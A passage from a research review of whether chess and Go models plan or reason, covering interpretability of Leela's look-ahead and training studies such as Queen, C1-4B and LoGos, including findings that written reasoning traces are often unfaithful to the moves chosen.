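1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and run the network again. The team chose changes that strongly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

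If replacing activations lowers the probability of the correct move, those activations held information that the network needed. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the follow-up move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. The average effect for the most influential unrelated square was less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

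Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads, and each head in this model has 4,096 entries, one for every ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single entry to zero reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

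Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In the example, the rook heads could register what a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, the team blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up's destination square. The odds fell by at least the same amount in 60% of these puzzles. This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than the location of the information alone, because it suggests that the network computes what the follow-up would accomplish.

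Finally, the team trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the follow-up move's destination from the network's activations, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

These results come from unusually sharp positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would.

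In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the information about one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in the activations, though those of the fourth were faint.

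The evidence is weaker for the opponent's replies. When a reply landed on a square of its own, disrupting that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes suggest that the network represents the reply. Foreseeing replies is central to planning in a game, so this leaves a notable gap in the case for silent search. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

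### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can also find a winning move internally and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the final, move-choosing stage of the same Leela network to the activations after each layer, to see which move the network would play if its computation stopped there. In the paper's internal tournament, the network was rated 1082 without its last four layers, 1670 without its last layer, and 2268 with all of them. Much of its strength therefore arises in the late layers, around the point where Jenner and colleagues saw information about the follow-up reach the first move.

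In some puzzles, however, the network ranked the correct move first at a middle layer but not at the final layer. The team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network's final choice was a quiet move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, as a probe could identify the follow-up in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. The network's separate estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles.

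Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten solutions to a learned preference for safety. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't quite establish it, because puzzles reward sacrifices and a network that plays more boldly should do better at them anyway. With the same adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment does more than restore forgotten solutions.

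Explicit search corrects these errors more directly. The tree search that produces Leela's training data preferred the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, and the full engine solves them if it has enough time. Models can therefore look ahead without writing anything down, but not reliably, and a player that checks candidate moves one by one can catch mistakes that a single forward pass would miss.

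Leela shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead without writing anything down, but this may not hold for GPT or Gemini models, because Leela trains only on chess, receives the board directly and has a token for every square. Jenner and colleagues likewise say their results don't permit immediate conclusions about language models.

### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two kinds of system in a model called Queen. It joins a newer Leela network of 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model of 3 billion parameters with little training in chess. Added connections give the language model access to Leela's activations for all 64 squares at every token it writes. The results of any look-ahead Leela performs are therefore available before Queen writes its first word.

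Queen learned first to answer questions about positions and then to write explanations. In each of seven rounds, it analysed the positions after three promising moves, another language model merged these analyses into one, and Queen trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, which is 496 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and 626 above GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which played the same 32-game test at high effort. With so few games, Queen's rating has a margin of error of about 160 points either way. The test therefore can't show whether Queen is stronger or weaker than the median grandmaster, but its lead over the thinking models is far larger than the margin of error.

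Leela's network matters a lot, at least early in training. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the share of tactical puzzles in which the model's first move avoided a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The model's rating fell from 1782 to 514, the score for losing every game, so the true loss of strength may be larger. They ran this comparison before the seven rounds of improvement, so it doesn't show how the finished Queen would play without Leela. A version that kept the network but skipped the questions about positions also lost every game, so the network alone wasn't enough.

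In the published examples of Queen's output, the analysis names the best move before discussing any alternative. One example opens with a sentence about the endgame and then immediately recommends promoting a pawn. The output still looks like reasoning followed by a decision because a separate line naming the best move comes after the analysis.

The training texts follow the same order. A program picked the candidate move with the best numerical evaluation of the three, then instructed the language model that merged the analyses to recommend it, even if the prose seemed to favour another. So Queen learned from explanations written to support a move that had already been chosen. The opening remarks about the position might still influence its move, but the comparison with alternatives comes too late to do so.

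Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen copies Leela's choice and then adds an explanation. They gave Queen 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and it disagreed with Leela in 53.8% of them. This rules out exact copying but is weak evidence of independent reasoning, because a slightly inaccurate reading of Leela's preferences would also produce many disagreements when the best moves are almost tied.

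The lines of play that the models write down point the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues checked both the first move of each predicted line and the line as a whole for mistakes:

| Model | First move sound, tactical puzzles | Whole line sound, tactical puzzles | First move sound, ordinary positions | Whole line sound, ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
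| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

Queen leads Gemini on the puzzles by about 9 points for the first move but only 2 for the whole line. When Queen's first move was sound, its whole line was also sound 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini. This comparison is rough because the models succeeded on different puzzles and their lines may differ in length. Still, it suggests that Queen's advantage comes more from choosing a move than from working out what follows, as we would expect if much of its strength comes from Leela.

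Leela's network is also stronger by itself than Queen is. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to put the network's knowledge into words. Comparing the moves Queen gives when made to answer immediately with those it gives after a full analysis would show whether its writing improves its play.

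## Does training a model to reason about chess make it play better?

Language models that train on chess reasoning usually play better afterwards, sometimes much better. It is less clear that the reasoning causes the improvement, because the training data also includes thousands of good moves. Queen, for example, improved greatly when Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on explanations, but it could draw on Leela's chess network throughout. Other teams have trained models without such help, and some of these teams compared versions of the same base model that were trained to write different things.

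### Two stages, and the control they need

Most of these experiments begin with imitation. Researchers collect positions for which an engine has already found the best move, and attach a reasoning trace to each. The model learns to predict the trace and then the move from the position, token by token, as in pretraining. Without this stage, a weak model would find so few good moves that the next stage would have almost nothing to reward.

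Reinforcement learning follows, much as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several traces for each new position, and a program scores only the move each trace ends in. The reward can be all-or-nothing or reflect the chance of winning after the move. If no trace finds the best move, the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, but a reward based on the chance of winning still favours a move with a 60% chance over one with 30%. Liu and colleagues used a version of this method with two rounds of imitation, first on discussions of chess and then on games from ChessArena.

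Every example that teaches the model a reasoning trace also teaches it a move. To measure what the trace contributes, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on the same positions and moves without the traces, then have it answer immediately during reinforcement learning, for the same rewards. If the two copies end up equally strong, the improvement came from chess knowledge. Switching off the trace after training is a different test, because a model that has always written before moving may play badly without writing only because it never practised that.

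### Teaching prose from an engine's line

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from an open Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters that solved almost none of their test puzzles. For each training puzzle, Stockfish supplied its best line of play for both sides, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned that line into four to ten sentences of analysis. Gemini also received the puzzle's theme and difficulty, and an instruction to reason as if it didn't know the solution. The student model, C1-4B, learned from about 39,000 of these analyses. Its prompts contained the position with a list of the pieces and legal moves, but none of the hints Gemini received.

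The test had 900 puzzles and counted only the first move:

| Model | Correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1-4B after imitation | 40.9% | 188 |
| C1-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 |

After training to imitate its teacher's traces, the student solved one more puzzle than the teacher. The teacher had Stockfish's answers when it wrote the traces but not during the test, which makes this result less surprising. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward then added 7.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6. On the hardest group of puzzles, the score fell from 26 to 22 out of 100. Tang and colleagues suspect that the traces for hard puzzles don't capture the real logic, but a difference of four puzzles could easily be chance.

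The team also tried different teachers and instructions with about 8,000 traces. The standard recipe scored 20.1%. Scores ranged from 16.3%, when Gemini wasn't told to pretend ignorance, to 22.8%, when the stronger Gemini 3 Pro wrote the traces. The wording of the traces probably matters somewhat, although each comparison has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The number of traces mattered far more. The score rose to 29.7% with 16,000 traces and 40.9% with 39,000. But more traces also meant more of Stockfish's moves, and no run used the moves alone. Most of C1-4B's improvement could therefore come from the moves, particularly as it writes so little before answering.

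### A plateau at 25–30%

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, mostly skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning. They trained three open models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt contained the FEN and the legal moves, with instructions to compare candidate moves and consider the replies. One version of the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for anything else. The other version was the winning chance that Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network assigned to the chosen move.

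The graded reward generally worked better, and the all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models. Even so, every model's score on the test puzzles levelled off at 25–30% or below, whereas the network that supplied the grades solves 95.4% of them. To test whether the models just lacked good examples of reasoning, Hwang and colleagues had two of them imitate about 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. Those two models wrote fuller analyses but levelled off at about the same score, and one did worse than before.

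Hwang and colleagues think the models knew too little chess to begin with. Asked to write out the board after one to five moves, none of the models ever got it right, and the chat versions did little better than chance at choosing between two moves. In their view, reinforcement learning can strengthen what a model already knows but can't add missing knowledge. C1-4B's results suggest that imitation can add it, with enough examples. C1-4B was still weak after training on 8,000 traces, and Hwang and colleagues used only an eighth as many. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since Hwang and colleagues required every move of the solution.

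This study included models that learned the best moves without a reasoning trace. They scored lower than the models with graded rewards, which Hwang and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning helps. But the models with graded rewards also received much more information. The models without a trace imitated one best move per position. During reinforcement learning, the others made eight attempts at each of the 19,200 positions, and a network trained on billions of Stockfish's evaluations graded all 153,600 attempts. The comparison would be fair only if the models without a trace had received the same grades.

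The prompts also revealed which moves gave check or checkmate, because they listed legal moves in the notation that human players use, which marks check with "+" and checkmate with "#". When the team switched to UCI, which has no such marks, performance dropped substantially. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because UCI appears less often in the models' original training data, but the loss of the marks could also explain the drop. In one published trace, the model places Black's king in the centre when it is in the corner. It describes Qg7#, which is mate, as "direct but risky", and then plays it. The prompt had already labelled the move as mate, so the model didn't need to work that out from the position.

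### Good moves with poor reasoning

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) varied the imitation stage of training. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, on a fixed budget of 15 million tokens, each time featuring a different kind of example. They then applied reinforcement learning on four tasks: choosing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The model always wrote a reasoning trace during this second stage, even if it had imitated only bare moves in the first.

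The table covers the first task, in which the model must choose a move without being given a list of legal moves. Each cell shows the result after imitation, then after reinforcement learning. A rank of 1 means the engine's best legal move and 0 means the worst, so random legal moves would average 0.5. Trivial moves are advances of the edge pawns and small shuffles of the king or rook.

| Featured examples | Legal-move rate | Average rank of legal moves | Trivial moves |
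|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's better answers, with traces | 37% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.60 | 5% → 48% |
| Another model's explanations of an engine's line | 36% → 71% | 0.60 → 0.54 | 3% → 42% |
| Stockfish's search, told in stock phrases | 40% → 67% | 0.61 → 0.53 | 3% → 46% |
| Short facts about the board | 44% → 72% | 0.59 → 0.54 | 3% → 40% |
| The best move alone | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 | 4% → 31% |
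| The best line (4 to 6 plies) and its effect on the evaluation | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 2% → 64% |
| *Larger runs with mixed examples* | | | |
| Mostly best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 3% → 12% |
| Mostly best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 3% → 25% |
| Best moves, then best lines | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 2% → 22% |

In the first four rows, reinforcement learning led the models to play legal moves far more often, but not better ones. By the end, at least 40% of their answers were trivial moves, which are usually legal and rarely disastrous. Among the smaller runs that featured a single kind of example, only the one with bare best moves clearly got better at choosing among legal moves. The larger runs did much better, and the best of them finished well ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose legal moves average 0.66. But the model from that best run still played full games poorly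 against o3, and in a set of unusual positions it found the mate only 14.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

The examples without prose had an advantage in this comparison. A best move takes about four tokens, so a million tokens can hold 250,000 engine-approved moves but only 4,000 traces of 250 tokens each. The prose also contained a lot of padding. In a separate experiment, a small model learned to predict 71% of the tokens in the stock-phrase examples with near certainty because the phrases kept recurring. The results therefore support training on dense chess information, but they can't show how traces and bare moves would compare on the same positions.

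The data that produced the best moves did not always produce the soundest reasoning. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning traces from 1 to 10 on effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness (whether the answer followed from the trace). In the larger runs, the average of the three scores fell from 5.0 to 2.2 during reinforcement learning with mostly best moves, rose from 4.9 to 5.1 with mostly best lines, and fell from 5.1 to 4.8 with both. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that practice with whole lines teaches a model how positions develop, which it can then put into words. However, the average fell from 4.2 to 2.4 in the smaller best-line run, so best lines alone don't prevent a decline in reasoning quality. The judge's faithfulness scores also correlated only moderately with those of two of the researchers (0.68 and 0.43).

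One trace from the larger best-move run received the lowest possible score for faithfulness. It covers moving the king to f2 and then the need to activate the rooks, but the model's answer is b2b3, a pawn move that the trace never mentions. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think such a model may be trying to justify a move it has already chosen, but this trace doesn't justify b2b3. Over the same training, the model's average rank rose from 0.62 to 0.82. Its moves improved as its text became less related to them, so the content of the text can hardly account for the improvement. The extra tokens may still have given the model useful computation. Reinforcement learning without a trace would test that, but no run included this.

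Although some aspects of the traces got worse in the same run, the share of legal moves among those the traces mentioned rose from 48% to 83%, even though the reward did not depend on this. Across the runs, models whose traces were more accurate and better reasoned after imitation also tended to be stronger at the end of training. Those models generally started out better at the tasks too, so the quality of their reasoning may reflect their knowledge of chess.

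### The same puzzles with and without a trace

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, though only for imitation. Their models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained only on chess. Each move consists of four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for special cases such as check. The models first learned to predict human games from Lichess, then trained on puzzles.

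Their traces contain only possible continuations of the game, with no prose. For each training puzzle, a separate network sampled eight first moves and, on average, eight continuations of each, about five moves long. A program wrote these lines out one after another, followed by the chosen line as the answer. A published example from a trained model shows that a trace can contain errors and still lead to the right move. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on f7 with the queen, because a knight protects the queen there. In one line of the trace, the knight retreats first, but the model still marks the queen's capture as checkmate and then has a black knight take the queen. Another line lists the immediate mate, and the model plays it. In a public demo, *Play Chess Against a Reasoning LLM*, the 680-million-parameter version sometimes chooses an illegal move after reasoning.

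As a control, Shen and colleagues trained models on the same number of puzzles with and without traces. They measured how often one attempt solves a puzzle (pass@1) and how often at least one of 16 attempts does (pass@16). Models trained without traces had the higher pass@1. At 200 and 680 million parameters, those trained with traces had the higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. The traces also made the models' answers more varied. A player gets only one attempt at each move, so pass@1 is the measure that matters in a game, and at this stage training with traces lowered it.

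This is a fairer test than any of the others, but some details put the traces at a disadvantage:

- The model has to predict the opponent's replies in its trace and may analyse a different defence from the one in the puzzle. When the team inserted the real replies, pass@1 improved.
- Training gave every token equal weight. A three-move answer has 12 tokens, while 64 lines of five moves would have 1,280, so the model got relatively little practice at answering.
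- An adjustment that should have helped the models handle longer texts was missing by mistake. Adding it improved the results, particularly for small models.

Shen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning only to the models with traces, because it benefits from their varied answers. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

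Training changed the models' written search as well as their moves. The traces covered more alternatives and contained better moves for both sides, and the models more often chose the best candidate they had written down. But the models didn't look further ahead. Even after 1,000 training steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained a complete solution four plies long. This is reasonable evidence that the models learned to use their traces, but it doesn't show that they improved more than they would have without traces. The models trained without traces also started with a higher pass@1.

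Chess knowledge from before the puzzles largely determined how well the models did in the end. Shen and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the pass@1 on puzzles after reinforcement learning, and L measures how badly the model predicted human games before it saw any traces. N is the model's size, T the number of tokens of human games it trained on, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, which grows mainly with T. At a given C, ranking the models from lowest to highest L almost reproduced their ranking from highest to lowest R, with a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value.

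### Writing out a search tree

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) started with a much stronger player, a network with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on board games. Given a position, the network lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best one. Without search, it has an estimated rating of 2923.

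The team then trained this network to write a search as text, using trees built from Stockfish's evaluations. The prompt sets how many moves to examine at each point and how many plies to look ahead. The model works as follows:

1. It lists the legal moves in the current position with their values.
2. For each of the most promising moves, it writes the resulting board and the values of the opponent's replies.
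3. It continues in the same way until it reaches the requested depth.
4. It carries the values back to the start, assuming that each side picks its best move, and names a final choice.

In one example, the model's first list favours a move to d6, but after examining the replies, the model finds that a capture on g6 is the only winning move and plays it. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it wrote longer trees. The same network wrote the shorter and longer trees, so differences in training can't explain the improvement. This is the clearest case in these studies of written reasoning producing better moves.

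Dionisopoulos and colleagues' model gained little from training on Stockfish's search written out in stock phrases, although the text contained the same kind of reasoning that Schultz and colleagues used. Schultz and colleagues started from a network that could already track the board and judge moves well, and their notation has almost no filler. The weaker model may have gained so little because a written search is only as good as the positions and evaluations in it.

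Schultz and colleagues also used the original network in an external search like AlphaZero's, run by a separate program. Each line the program explores is one simulation. The search uses no engine, because the network also works out the legal moves and the new boards.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 |
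| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 |

With 2,000 simulations, the network should score about 84% against the same network without search. These ratings are on a scale for fast games, and the versions that search would be too slow to play them. Braun's small network gained 798 points from its first 100 searches, but it started more than 1,200 points lower on its own scale and had more errors that search could correct.

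External search added up to 286 points, but the program that directs the network does the planning. In the written version, the model does all the planning in its own text. The team stopped those games once one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable.

### The gains side by side

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their gains can't be ranked. They can be compared by what each one left out:

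| Study | Gain | Closest comparison without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Near 0 to 48.1% of first moves | None |
| Hwang and colleagues | Plateau at 25–30% of whole puzzles | Imitation of best moves, with no reinforcement learning |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | Average rank up from 0.58 to 0.83 in the best run | Imitation of best moves, but traces in all reinforcement learning |
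| Shen and colleagues | Higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning | Same number of puzzles, imitation only; pass@1 was higher without traces |
| Schultz and colleagues | Up to 286 points from external search; written search also helps | Same network with little or no search |

Nobody in this group of studies ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with a reasoning trace and once without. The experiment would not be difficult, because the reward depends only on the move and a model that answers in about four tokens takes far less compute to train than one that writes hundreds or thousands. If chess knowledge accounts for most of the improvement, the two versions should play about equally well. If the models calculate in their traces, the version that writes them should play better, with a larger advantage on puzzles with long solutions than on those with a familiar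 one-move answer.

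## How much does written reasoning help in Go?

The main studies of Go, like those of chess training, never compare one model with and without a reasoning trace on the same positions, so they give only indirect evidence of what the trace adds. For general-purpose thinking models, that evidence is mostly discouraging. On one test, the thinking models scored far below a network that imitates beginners. On another, DeepSeek-R1 did no better than a non-thinking model that wrote about a fifth as much. One language model chooses moves about as well as a network that imitates professionals, but it learned from millions of positions that KataGo had analysed.

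### A bigger game with less to read

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the average number of legal moves per position at about 250 in Go and 35 in chess, and the length of a typical game at about 150 moves in Go and 80 in chess. These figures imply about 3.9 billion four-ply sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess, and roughly 10³⁶⁰ and 10¹²⁴ sequences for whole games. No reasoning trace could cover more than a tiny fraction of either game tree. In Go, a trace can't sensibly cover even every first move, so a model has to pick out the few moves worth writing about.

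That knowledge is hard to get from text. Ma and colleagues collected more than 5 million game records by strong players but only about 100,000 positions with commentary. They say written material on Go is scarce but don't compare it with the amount for chess.

Go positions are also easy to misread. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty, so a model that misplaces one stone can mistake a safe group of ten stones for a doomed one. Late in the game the board may hold well over a hundred stones, while a chess board never holds more than 32 pieces.

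### How LoGos learned Go

LoGos is a language model that Ma and colleagues trained to choose Go moves and explain them. They started from two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, as in most of the chess projects.

For the imitation stage, Ma and colleagues took 10 million positions from the game records. KataGo listed its ten most promising moves in each position, with a likely continuation and a win rate for each move. A program then turned these results into text using a fixed template, which covers whose turn it is, what follows each of several candidate moves, which candidate is best, and the answer. In the published example, White's three candidates have win rates of 52.4%, 51.8% and 51.5%, and the answer is the first of these. The researchers mixed these texts with the commented positions and with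 long reasoning traces about mathematics, code and other general subjects.

The long traces in this mixture were not about Go, so the model had to develop its own way of reasoning about the game during reinforcement learning. A new prompt told it to analyse the position, compare several moves and reflect before answering. It wrote 16 attempts per position, and each attempt earned a reward based on KataGo's ranking of the move and on the model's own estimate of the win rate:

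| Move the model names | Reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | 1 − 0.1e |
| Second or third choice | 0.8 − 0.1e − 0.2g |
| Fourth to tenth choice | 0.6 − 0.1e − 0.2g |
| Any other move, in the right format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 |

Here e measures the error in the estimated win rate, and g measures how far the chosen move's win rate falls short of the best move's. Both equal 10x / (1 + 10x), where x is the error or the shortfall as a fraction, so they rise from 0 towards 1 as x grows. Suppose the model names KataGo's third choice, which is 5 percentage points worse than the first, and its win rate estimate is also off by 5 points. Then x is 0.05 in both cases, e and g are both one third, and the reward is 0.8 − 0.033 − 0.067 = 0.70. If the model had named KataGo's first choice with the same error in the estimate, the reward would be 0.97.

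The model gets no reward for its explanation. Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding only the first choice, or rewarding the top three equally, and both versions ended with lower scores. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that a graded reward generally worked better in chess.

### The 1,000-position test

Ma and colleagues built KataGo-Bench-1K, a test of 1,000 positions from games between players of various strengths. The table also gives scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The KataGo-HumanSL networks imitate human players of a given rank. Go ranks run from 18 kyu, a beginner, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan, the level of top amateurs and professionals.

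| Model | Go positions | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 86.7% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-7B, trained on R1's traces | 0.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-32B, trained on R1's traces | 4.7% | 46.7% |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 18 kyu | 67.4% | – |
| KataGo-HumanSL, 1 dan | 79.7% | – |
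| KataGo-HumanSL, 9 dan | 87.8% | – |
| LoGos-7B | 88.1% | 40.0% |
| LoGos-32B | 88.6% | 56.7% |

The scoring is generous. A move counts as right if it matches any of the candidates KataGo listed, and there can be ten, so even the network that imitates a beginner is right two-thirds of the time. A random legal move would be right in about 4% of positions. LoGos-32B's lead of 0.8 points over the 9-dan network is well within the margin of error of nearly 3 points.

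Skill at mathematical reasoning doesn't carry over to this test. DeepSeek-R1 has the best mathematics score in the table but the lowest Go score of the three large general models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest Go score of the three, and its low mathematics score suggests that its thinking mode was off. Ma and colleagues presented this work at a 2025 conference, so all the general models date from that year or earlier.

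Qwen models trained on R1's traces scored much higher in mathematics than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions, but lower in Go. The Go gap is clear at 7 billion parameters, but at 32 billion it is only 2.1 points, about the size of its margin of error. Ma and colleagues also trained all four models on Go using reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. None reached the 18-kyu network's 67.4%, and the models with R1's training again scored lower. Practice at long reasoning about other subjects evidently didn't teach the models what Go requires.

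Losing track of the board may explain some of the low scores. The standard prompt lists only the moves so far, and in ChessArena, DeepSeek-R1 could rarely rebuild the board from such a list. LoGos had a milder version of this problem, and its accuracy declined as games grew longer. Ma and colleagues then added the current board to the prompt, as a grid with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty point, and repeated the training. Accuracy then stayed high even after 200 moves. The original LoGos was free to reconstruct the board in its trace, but apparently couldn't do so reliably.

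### LoGos in whole games

Ma and colleagues had LoGos play against the three general models, several of the imitation networks, and Golaxy-GiantElephant, a Go program about as strong as a mid-level professional. They conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level, citing a correlation of 0.92 between scores on the 1,000 positions and Elo ratings from a tournament among several models.

That correlation is less useful near the top of the scale. The 5-dan network scores 85.5% and the 9-dan network 87.8%, a gap of 2.3 points between players of very different strength. A player can also choose one of KataGo's ten candidates on nearly every turn and still lose because of one or two large errors.

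In one game against Golaxy-GiantElephant, LoGos held a clear advantage for 160 moves, then made several mistakes and lost the lead within the next 40. At one point, after Black played H8, LoGos wrote that it had to answer there. KataGo rated H16, on the other side of the board, higher. Replying near the opponent's last move is a common pattern in Go and easy to learn from game records. Deciding that the reply can wait requires comparing moves across the whole board, which written analysis should help with.

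### How much does LoGos owe to its trace?

In the closest thing to a test of whether written reasoning helps, Ma and colleagues changed the imitation stage. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model on bare moves instead of KataGo's written-out analysis, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as LoGos. That model stayed below 50%, while LoGos reached 88%.

This looks like strong support for written analysis, unlike the chess results of Dionisopoulos and colleagues, where bare best moves produced the better player. They held the number of tokens fixed, so their bare moves covered far more positions. In the Go experiment, LoGos's texts gave several good moves for each position, with continuations and win rates, while the bare-move version got one move. The extra information could account for much of the gap. Both Go models also wrote traces during reinforcement learning, so the experiment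 doesn't isolate the effect of writing.

LoGos's explanations are much less reliable than its moves. More than twenty amateur players assessed its answers, and in the published counts they judged 218 of 226 moves correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. Some errors concern vocabulary. In one position LoGos correctly plays D17 but calls it a star point, one of the marked points on the board, when the star point is D16. Such an error may not have affected the choice of move.

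Some of the written reasoning can hardly have contributed to the choice of move. In one opening position, LoGos attributes a win rate of 52.3% to "AI analysis", gives two other moves the same win rate, and then chooses among the three on general principles. LoGos has no engine to consult, so it produces these win rates from memory, in the form of KataGo's output. Another trace describes the player picking up a fan and waving it.

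*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested more directly whether such terms match the board. A move gives atari if it leaves an opposing group with a single liberty, threatening to capture it on the next turn. The researchers gave a version of LoGos-7B extra training on Go terms, win rates and commentary, then showed it 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. A certain move gives atari in only the first position of each pair. The model labelled the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs, while random guessing would average 25%. In 58.1% of the pairs, it called the move atari both times.

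Wrong labels went together with wrong evaluations. In the second positions, the move that no longer gives atari is usually terrible, with an average win rate of 4.6% according to KataGo, compared with 48.6% for a better alternative. When the model clearly preferred one of the two moves, it chose the terrible one 90.8% of the time if it had called that move atari, and 50.0% of the time if it had correctly said there was no atari. These percentages rest on only about 65 and 22 cases, because the model usually put both moves' win rates on the same side of 50%. The label may influence the evaluation, or both may come from the same misreading of the board. Chen and colleagues didn't test which, and their extra training may have changed LoGos.

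### Mastermind-Go

In an earlier project, *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on KataGo's evaluations and on explanations from Go books. The resulting model, Mastermind-Go, could write out the complete board after a given move with 96.1% accuracy, up from 0% before training. On average, its estimates were off by 1.7 points for the score and 4.5 percentage points for the win rate. To estimate the score, it predicts which player owns each part of the board, then calls a small program to count the points.

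Wang and colleagues didn't have the model play any games of Go, so these results show that a language model can learn to track and evaluate a Go board, but not that it can plan. They did compare answers with and without intermediate reasoning in Doudizhu, a Chinese card game. The version that predicted its opponents' replies before choosing a move matched an expert program's play 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the version that answered directly. A separately trained part of the system supplied those predictions, so the gain doesn't come from written reasoning alone.

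### Life-and-death problems

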